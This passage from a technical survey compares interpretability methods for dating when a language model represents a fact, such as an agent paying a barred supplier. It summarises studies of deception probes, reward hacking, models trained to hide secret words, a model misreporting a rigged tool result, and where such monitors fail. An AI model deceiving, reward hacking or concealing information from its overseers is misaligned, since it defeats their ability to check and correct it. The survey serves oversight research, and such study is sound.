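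*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data. A probe identified which of ten emotions a text described, with 63.6% accuracy. With shuffled labels its accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a classifier that used only word counts and frequencies, without access to the model, reached 54.6%. The words alone were therefore enough to achieve more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

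### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb:

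| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. For the payments agent, a researcher could give each supplier a random status that stays the same across runs. If a probe can learn these statuses, it may also have memorised which suppliers are really barred. Testing on suppliers that never appear in the training data prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising suppliers, but it could still rely on a correlate that new suppliers share, such as the foreign account.

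Low selectivity has more than one explanation. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe had higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its prompting-based probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst of the methods compared, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

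Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She sends him the labels in blocks. After each block, they both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length in bits is

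*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which she sends uncompressed, and *K* is the number of possible labels. The probe trained on the first *i* blocks assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose there are 64 runs, each labelled barred or not barred. One probe guesses the first 8 labels, which takes 1 bit each, and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, which takes 0.074 bits each. The labels therefore take 8 + 56 × 0.074 ≈ 12 bits in total. Another probe guesses the first 32 labels and then does equally well, which takes 32 + 32 × 0.074 ≈ 34 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the first has found a much stronger regularity.

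On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe had an accuracy of 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random tags. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had the longer description (302 kilobits against 173). Description length therefore detects memorisation that accuracy can miss. It does not detect when a probe has learned a simple correlate of the fact, because a rule such as "barred if the account is foreign" takes very few bits to describe.

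### Comparing the probe with a reader of the text

A researcher can test whether the wording alone predicts the labels by training a second classifier on the same labels using only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text-only baseline, and reports the difference in percentage points.

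The difference varies greatly with the content. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied responses that tell users what they want to hear. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) included positive and negative sentiment, which can depend on combinations such as "not bad" that word counts handle poorly. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) measured how many unsafe items a second check could catch after a safety classifier had missed them.

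| Content | Text only | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | AUROC 0.91–0.97 | 0.01–0.03 higher |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC 0.84–0.88 | 0.03–0.08 higher |
| Sentiment | AUROC 0.83 | AUROC 0.97 |
| Missed unsafe items | 7–56% caught | 29–81% caught |

A text baseline can also undermine a strong probe result. In one experiment, models had to take an action at a low, set rate. They decided when to act by converting characters to numbers, doing some arithmetic and comparing the result with a threshold. A probe for this procedure had an AUROC of 0.94 overall, 0.97 on coding tasks and 0.83 on email tasks. A classifier that used only word counts from the prompts reached 0.90 overall. It could rely on words such as "ascii" and "divide" because the prompts had described the method. In one pair of prompts, the harmless prompt described the steps and the other only hinted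 at them, and the probe scored the harmless one higher. A date from this probe could therefore reflect either the model's decision procedure or just the vocabulary associated with it.

A supposed probe of an agent sometimes uses only the text of its transcripts. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) wanted to identify agents that had earned a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task. They trained a small, separate network to turn each transcript into 128 numbers, then fitted a linear probe to those numbers rather than to the agent's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.947, but it fell to 0.621 when they removed the agent's written reasoning from the transcripts. Part of this fall occurred because the network had never been trained on stripped transcripts; a network trained on them from scratch reached 0.763. The commands and their results therefore contained some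 evidence of cheating, but the agent's prose contained much more. Even if a probe of the agent's activations had scored 0.947 on these runs, that score alone would not have shown that it detected anything beyond the prose.

How much should a probe have to add? A standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit. Activations are computed from the text the model receives, so they cannot contain more information about a fact *F* than that text does:

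*I*(*F*; activations) ≤ *I*(*F*; text)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect reader of the full text would always do at least as well as a probe. A probe can show that the model has done some of the processing needed to extract the fact and put the result in a form that is easy to read. A probe that does modestly better than word counts might do no better than a stronger text classifier.

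A tie can also mislead. In the payments run, a search for the word "barred" finds the fact perfectly at step 4, so no probe could do better there, however well the model represents the fact. A fairer test gives both the classifier and the probe only what the agent writes afterwards. If the researcher forces matched runs to continue with identical text, the classifier must score exactly 0.5. A probe can still separate the runs, but it might be detecting the words the model was about to write before the researcher overrode them.

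### What the step number gives away

A classifier can score fairly well from step position alone, even in a dataset that looks balanced. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of barred and clean payments runs, each with ten steps, where a step is labelled positive if the agent has already read that the supplier is barred. Steps 5 to 10 of the barred runs are positive and all other steps are negative. A classifier that uses only whether the step number is at least 5 ranks every positive step above 8 of the 14 negative steps in each pair of runs and ties with the other 6. Its AUROC is (8 + 3)/14 ≈ 0.79, although it uses no information about the supplier. Comparing only steps with the same number lowers this to 0.5.

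Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested for this problem with control tasks. They took the activation at each token of a model's written reasoning, inserted it into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Over 25 tasks, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted correctness from the activation with an average AUROC of 0.836. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so the probe might have been estimating position. In one control, all activations at the same position shared a random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognising positions. It scored 0.615. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among questions at each position, which preserved the success rate there, and the probe scored 0.552. Position therefore explains only part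 of the original result. When trained on one task and tested on another, the probes also beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings, though the average AUROC fell to 0.663.

The way agent failures are labelled can make a method that has learned only position in the run appear to detect understanding. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline or a shop and failed without raising an error. The task was to name the step at which failure became unavoidable. In three groups of runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, so no single action had made success impossible, and by convention the label went to the point where they stopped. By replaying the runs, the researchers could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596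 failures. On those 66, naming the last step did little better than guessing. A dating method could therefore score 90% on the full set by learning where the labels usually fall.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether activations show that a run has failed. Their method measures how far each step's activations lie from the average in successful runs and scores the run by the largest distance. It had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps, 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for a baseline that compares the text. Controlling for length lowered the method's AUROC to 0.679, so the activations added information beyond length, but less than 0.787 suggests. When the researchers replaced the model that played the customer, the text baseline's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A probe that beats a text baseline with one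 simulated customer might therefore not beat it with another.

### Holding the text fixed

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, showed the model the same text each time to rule out differences in the text. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing flawed tests. A model could cheat, for instance by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The researchers wanted to know when during training a model begins to represent that a solution is wrong, that the tests will accept it anyway, and how the trick works.

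The researchers assembled a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions. They asked every checkpoint (saved version of the model) the same questions about the same solutions and read the activations just before it answered. If they had read activations while the model wrote its own programs, a rising score could have reflected only a change in those programs. For each kind of content, they took the difference between the average activations for high-scoring and low-scoring answers at training step 200, then applied that direction unchanged to the other checkpoints.

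Probes could read the model's assessment of correctness from about training step 22, its prediction of what the tests accept from about step 43, and its reasoning about the exploit from about step 96. All three appeared in the model's answers slightly later, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained cheating began at about step 164. The probes' AUROCs peaked between 0.85 and 0.90 on new examples and were still 0.81 to 0.86 on kinds of exploit that the researchers had left out of training. With shuffled labels, the probes scored near chance.

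A change in the programs cannot explain this sequence, but the labels limit what it shows. The labels came from the model's own answers, which two other models graded, so the probes predicted what the model was about to say about a solution, correct or not. The answers and activations also have different scales, so the lead of four to seven steps depends on where each threshold is set. A direction taken from step 200 could also miss an earlier form of the same content, which would make its date too late. These dates mark stages of training rather than points in an agent's run, where a matched pair can rule out a change in the input.

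### Probes in new settings

Correlates tend to change from one setting to another, so a probe that works on unfamiliar material is harder to dismiss as detecting only a correlate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a prominent example from 2025, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on simple material from models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them where models deceived spontaneously, for instance about insider trading. They trained one probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth, and another on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest.

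von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt both probes for Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The role-play probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941 and the statement probe with 0.862. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could have succeeded by reading the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the role-play probe still scored 0.819, while the statement probe fell to 0.438, which is below chance.

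In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. The role-play probe scored 0.393 and the statement probe 0.170, which suggests that both partly detect whether the model is following instructions. All eight probes from earlier work failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give false answers. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and 1.000 on the three tests, though they had designed its training data with these confusions in mind.

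Other evidence on transfer is also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that almost perfectly separated instructed deception from truthful responses but barely detected spontaneous deception. *Position* (2026) finds that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes often fired on harmless sarcasm, and on a deceptive line that the model was only reciting or translating. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to system prompt design, more than to training data or layer choice.

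Some of these confusions would make the date too early and others too late. A probe that responds to an instruction to deceive fires at the start of the run. A probe that detects broken rules might fire only when the payments agent drafts the transfer in step 8, not when it reads the bar.

Some broader probes transfer well. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks behaviour such as strategic deception and self-preservation into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, with few false alarms on ordinary conversations, so they probably did not rely on a narrow correlate of the training set. But they matched a strong language model acting as a judge, so they may have detected what a careful reader could already see in the conversation.

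*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an even higher score on agents that use tools, an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The result shows that GLM's activations distinguish transcripts with falsification from others. It does not show what Gemini represented when it wrote them, or when it began to represent it. The share of positive runs that the probe detected also depended on the alarm threshold, falling from 56.8% when the probe could flag 2% of neutral turns to 18.9% when it could flag only 1%.

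### When a probe finds nothing

Some early studies took a low probe score to mean that the model did not represent a property, as Belinkov notes. Alain and Bengio show why this is unsafe by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognise the lion from it. Similarly, the later layers of an image-recognition network cannot add information about the image, yet in one such network, ResNet-50, a linear probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time and one near the output was wrong 31% of the time. The probe on the input failed because the information was in a form it could not use.

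A linear probe can miss a fact that a more flexible probe would find. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on sentence structure, their simplest probe identified 89.0% of the links between words, while a neural network identified 92.3%. They take this as a sign that a simple function cannot extract all of the structure. The fact may also be spread across many activations. Naagarajan and Streif decomposed activations into thousands of features and found that, in a customer-service setting, the best single feature detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the whole activation vector.

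Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probe for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.52, close to chance, on questions about causal judgement. Yet when they used the same activations to build a separate direction for each question and shifted the model's state towards it, the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. This gain shows that the activations differed in ways that affected the model's output and that a single linear probe for the whole task had missed. It does not show that the model knew the answers, because Mehrafarin and Konstas had used the correct answers to sort the activations.

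Researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. A simple probe is less able to compute the fact itself. Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov summarises, recommend the most complex probe for estimating how much information a representation contains. For dating, that advice gives an uninformative answer. Once the register has returned the supplier's number, a decoder with unlimited power could combine it with the list of barred numbers and find the bar immediately, whether or not the model ever did, so the date would always be the entry date. A linear probe supports a narrower claim that does depend on what the model has done, because it dates when the model first made the fact linearly readable at the chosen layer and tokens.

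A planted signal helps to interpret a miss. The researcher puts a known fact into test runs at a chosen step, in varied wording, and counts how often and how soon the probe detects it. She can also add a direction of known strength to saved activations to find the weakest signal that the probe picks up. Suppose it detects 60% of planted facts by the payment and fires falsely in 1% of clean runs. If there was an even chance that the model represented the bar in a particular run, a miss lowers that chance to

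0.4 / (0.4 + 0.99) ≈ 29%

If a probe detects 99% of planted facts, a miss would lower the probability that the model represents the fact to about 1%. Both figures assume that the model represents the real fact in the same form and as strongly as the planted one. If the planted fact is easier to detect than the real one, the probe will seem more sensitive than it is.

A decoding date is therefore at best the latest point at which the representation could have begun. If the probe responded to a correlate or computed the fact itself, the model may not have represented the fact until later, so the date sets no bound. If the probe detects the bar at step 6 of the payments run and passes the controls for wording, position and memorisation, the model had represented the bar for at least three steps before the agent paid.

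## Which other methods can date a fact?

A linear probe is trained on labelled runs to detect one fact that the researcher chose in advance. Other methods can work without labels, detect facts that nobody thought to look for, or describe an activation in English. But they use different amounts of the run as input, so the same decoding date can mean different things.

### Attention probes

An attention probe reads every token up to the current one and learns which of them matter. It scores each activation with a learned vector *q*, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and applies a linear probe to the weighted average:

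*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ)

*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *b*), with both sums running over tokens up to *t*

This probe suits facts that are readable at only a few tokens, because the researcher doesn't need to know which tokens those are. Like any probe with memory, it can show only that the fact was represented by a given token, although its weights give some indication of where the evidence is.

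Pooling can make the date too late. Suppose the word "barred" gets a score of 5 and every other token gets a score of 0. With *n* other tokens, the weight on "barred" is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *n*), which is 0.60 for 100 tokens but only 0.07 for 2,000. If the agent had read long instructions before it opened the register, the probe could fail to detect the fact altogether.

Pooling can also make the date too early. Suppose a payment needs approval only if it is large and goes abroad. One token reveals the amount and another reveals the destination account. A probe that sums contributions from each token can cross its threshold as soon as both tokens have appeared, even if the model has never combined the two facts.

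### Lenses

At its last layer, a language model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final operation to an earlier layer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it as

LLₖ(*h*) = topₖ(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

where *W*ᵤ is the matrix that produces the scores and the output is the *k* highest-ranked tokens. The method needs no training. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map for each layer, fitted so that the result resembles the model's final prediction. It can therefore show a word at a layer where the model has not yet computed it, which matters more for dating by layer than for dating by token.

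Both lenses read a single token, so they have the same time resolution as a linear probe. To date the bar, a researcher would list words such as "barred" and "blocked" and find the first token at which one of them appears in the lens's top ten. This rule needs a threshold set on clean runs, especially if the search covers many layers.

The main weakness of these lenses is that they favour words the model is about to write. In step 6 the agent is checking an amount, so the list may consist of numbers even if the activation also carries the bar. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, met a similar problem with models they had trained to keep a word secret. Features common to all the assistant's responses dominated the raw activations, so they subtracted the original model's average activation and applied the lens to the difference. With matched runs, a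 researcher can subtract the clean run's activations instead.

A newer variant, the J-lens, can rank words that the model may use some time later. It multiplies the activation by a matrix *J* that estimates how a small change at this token affects the final layer at this and later tokens, averaged over many texts.

All three methods return single tokens, but many facts need a phrase. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", a model should first infer "black hole", but the J-lens shows only "black", at rank 8. Their Concept Lens uses such fragments and the prompt to propose phrases, derives a vector for each one, and compares it with the activation. Two versions ranked the unstated phrase in the top ten for 36.6% and 54.5% of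 2,400 prompts, on average over five models, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Adding the correct phrase to the candidates raised the rate to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so the method often failed because it had not proposed the phrase. Someone dating a known fact can avoid that problem by supplying the phrase, although these rates count a success at any of several layers.

Gong and colleagues also compared two logic problems, one of them self-contradictory. The model answered both by saying that Noor was the youngest. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" in the activations for one and "youngest person" for the other. The payments run is similar in that the agent's behaviour looks normal although its activations may differ.

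### Forced answering

Forced answering, which needs no access to activations, cuts a run off partway and makes the model answer immediately. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions by truncating the model's written reasoning and prompting it for A, B, C or D. The earliest cut from which the answers stay correct marks when the fact became accessible, but it doesn't directly show when the model represented the fact.

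The researcher can cut the run at any token, but each cut needs a fresh continuation, and usually several, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The researcher also has to ask the question in a copy of the run and then discard the copy, because an agent that has just answered a question about restrictions is no longer in the same state as the one that paid without mentioning any.

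Asking the question can also create the knowledge it is meant to detect. While answering, the model can retrieve activations from every layer at all earlier tokens, and it performs a few more rounds of computation before the answer appears. It may combine clues that it had not combined by the cut, which would make the date too early. In the payments run, the model can look up the record again, so the forced-answer date would match the entry date even if the agent had inferred little or nothing from the record. A less leading test would make the agent choose immediately between paying and holding the invoice, but a decision to pay would be ambiguous because the agent might have ignored a fact it could have reported.

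If the model conceals the fact, the estimated date will be too late or missing. The wording also matters, so a researcher should fix it in advance and test several versions.

*Reasoning Theater* pairs forced answering with a second model that reads the same partial reasoning. This monitor either predicts the answer or replies "N/A", an option meant to discourage it from solving the problem itself. When the forced answer is correct and the monitor replies "N/A", the answer was probably accessible to the first model before the text revealed it.

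### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into recognisable parts. It computes thousands of feature strengths *f* and rebuilds the activation from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. A person or a language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "sanctions and prohibitions".

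A network that extracts features can be trained without labels, and it gives each feature's strength at each token. The date is the first token at which a relevant feature becomes active. However, choosing the feature after looking at the run makes a false onset likely. If the network has 16,000 features and 0.1% of them differ by accident between the barred and the clean run, 16 features will seem to date the fact. The researcher should therefore choose the feature using other runs.

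A sparse autoencoder may also have no feature for the fact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic investigation of a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored it, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a known bias. A researcher who relied on it could have dated the behaviour but not the model's recognition that it was exploiting a bias.

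### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build the oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to read. Its prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation *v* to the vector *h* at each placeholder:

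*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the injected activation the same length as the vector it is added to. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone they prescribe. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received. This last task needs no labels, so it can supply unlimited training data.

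Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, models followed encoded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

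In these tests the oracle received the activations of the entire prompt, so a correct answer shows only that the information was somewhere in that span. Giving it the activations of one token at a time dates the fact more precisely. In either case, the oracle's training on neighbouring text is a problem. If it has learned to recover earlier tokens, it can reconstruct the register's reply and reason from it. If it has learned to predict later tokens, it can report what is likely to come next.

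One might expect an oracle to work best on a model whose activations it trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva found the reverse. They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each version and one on the original model. In the group where the effect was clearest, the oracles recovered the hidden word at these rates:

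| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had become poor at reporting "leaf" in particular. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", it assigned a much higher probability to "moon". A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the answer. Models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller.

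One possible explanation is that a word present throughout training never helps the oracle distinguish one answer from another. If so, an oracle that a company trained only on runs with barred suppliers could fail to detect that a supplier is barred. It would date that fact too late or not find it at all, and testing it on other facts would not reveal the problem.

### Natural language autoencoders

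An oracle needs a question, and a question can suggest its own answer. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair two models that start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives one activation *h* and writes a short text *z*. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

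*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. Before this, both models learn from summaries that another language model wrote, because without that start the describer produces nonsense. Then the reconstructor learns to reduce the error directly, while the describer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for texts that allow a better reconstruction. Quality is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means that the reconstruction does no better than the average activation and 1 means that it is perfect. The initial training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

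Two of their cases concern timing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such transcripts, that language appeared in descriptions well before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. In one transcript, "Russian" appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

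In the second case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed a mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features supported part of this account, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call. The date of the first reference to deception is less certain, because earlier descriptions may have left it out.

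In principle a description belongs to a single token, but each one takes about 500 tokens to write, and covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. If a researcher describes every 100th token and only a tenth of the descriptions mention a fact that is present throughout, the first mention will come about 1,000 tokens late on average. Similarly, in a test where a model could blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens per response, and the descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often than the model's own words did. Even descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion.

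Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce computation by describing the average activation over a window of tokens. How well this works depends on how long the content stays readable. A secret word was readable mainly at the start of the model's turn, so wider windows diluted it. When a model invented a result, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, and detection improved as the window widened, until the window was longer than the passage. A date from this method is an interval at least as wide as the window. In another version, the describer also receives a weighted average of all earlier activations, so it can only show that a fact was represented at or before a given token, as with an attention probe.

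### What descriptions reveal and what they leave out

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain what they call latent knowledge, which the model has but cannot readily report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essay writer's native language. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Across 32 wordings of the questions, the model was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document.

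The comparison does not rule out that the describer worked out the answer itself. The model received descriptions from several places in each document, with eight samples at each, and producing these took the describer a good deal of computation. The result also depends on the model, since descriptions could add less for Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate from the text alone.

Denamganaï's test asks whether a monitor can use a description to tell a true account from a false one. He took 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote short true statements, then altered one or two claims to make up to eight false rivals. A second language model read the description and chose a statement. Since some rivals look wrong without any evidence, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation and calculated

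gain = (AUC − AUC with the wrong description) / (1 − AUC with the wrong description)

The monitor's AUC for Qwen was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma the gain was about 25%. With the transcript, the same monitor gained 92% to nearly 100%. The logit lens, used in place of the descriptions, gave at most 7%, and an activation oracle that received one general request gave 19%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. So they could indicate that the payments agent was dealing with a supplier's record without reliably distinguishing "barred" from "active".

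A transcript can settle such questions, but it cannot settle the one in Denamganaï's second test, which was whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. He compared cases where a hint changed the answer with cases where it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Just before the answer, a linear probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The descriptions all came from one token, so descriptions from other tokens might mention one, but a researcher relying on them at that token would have found no date for information that the probe could detect.

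Good reconstruction does not rule out such failures. Suppose the describer always swapped "barred" and "active", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction error would be the same, but anyone reading the descriptions would get the status wrong. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling leaves the error unchanged. He also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder began with implausible descriptions. It ended with 0.68 of the variance explained, close to the normal 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with the normal 7.6%.

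### Reading, inferring and inventing

A reader that describes activations in English has language skills and knowledge of its own, so it can recover some of the agent's context from an activation and then infer the fact itself. The description is then correct, but the date marks when the reader could infer the fact, not when the agent inferred it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show how easily this can happen in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, the better method answered 64% correctly from activations, and the untrained model matched that from the text alone. With Ministral, another open model, the scores were 61% from activations and 68% from the text alone. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering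 from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the better method on most tasks. When the model reading the activations had learned facts that the target model had not, it often included them in its answers.

In the payments run, a describer might recover the supplier's name in step 2 and output "sanctioned company" because its own training data covered the sanctions. Like a flexible probe, it might also check the supplier's number against the list of barred numbers before the agent did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a describer with a single activation is less able to draw such inferences than a model that answers a follow-up question with the full context. A drawback of giving a describer more activations is that it may copy more of the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's results, a version that received 12 neighbouring activations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens on average,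 compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

Descriptions also contain false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. The descriptions usually got the general theme right but often got details wrong. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, which is a reason to require repetition before assigning a date. But repetition does not filter out an inference that the reader makes each time. Oracles can invent more, because they can build on what the question suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores shift by up to 10% after slightly rewording a question.

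Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate statements about the text in a short final phase of training. When they gave this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. Neither version rewarded accuracy about the model's inner state, which no judge could check.

### Controls for readers that use words

The most direct control is to compare matched runs whose text is identical after the register's reply. A blinded grader checks the reader's output from both runs for mentions of the bar. If the bar comes up equally often in both, the mentions come from the setting. Clean runs also give the false-onset rate. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two whose descriptions mentioned an evaluation, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

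Matched runs do not show whether the agent or the reader made an inference, because the record differs between the runs and the reader may recover it from the agent's activations. Giving a second reader only the text up to the token being examined shows how much could be inferred from the text alone. Random supplier names and statuses prevent the reader from using outside knowledge. Training a model to reconstruct the text from the same activations also helps. If that model recovers "status: barred", the reader could be quoting the record, so the reader's description is not evidence that the agent had recognised that the rule applies.

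A researcher using an oracle should ask it the same question with activations from an unrelated run, to measure how much of the answer comes from the question alone. To detect blind spots, she should plant the fact in test runs and compare the oracle with one that never trained on the agent's own activations. A linear probe on the same tokens can help distinguish between a fact that is absent from the activations and one that the oracle fails to report.

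Intervention provides a different kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. This suggests the description had captured something the model used, though a failed edit would not show that it hadn't.

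| Reader | Time resolution | Supervision needed | Main error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One token | Labels for the fact | Detects a correlate |
| Attention probe | "By this token" | Labels for the fact | Credits later tokens with earlier evidence |
| Logit or tuned lens | One token | None for the logit lens, unlabelled text for the tuned lens | Misses facts the model is not about to put into words |
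| Forced answering | Any cut, with a new continuation for each | A question and its correct answer | The question prompts a new inference |
| Sparse autoencoder features | One token | Unlabelled text, then labels for features | Has no feature for the fact |
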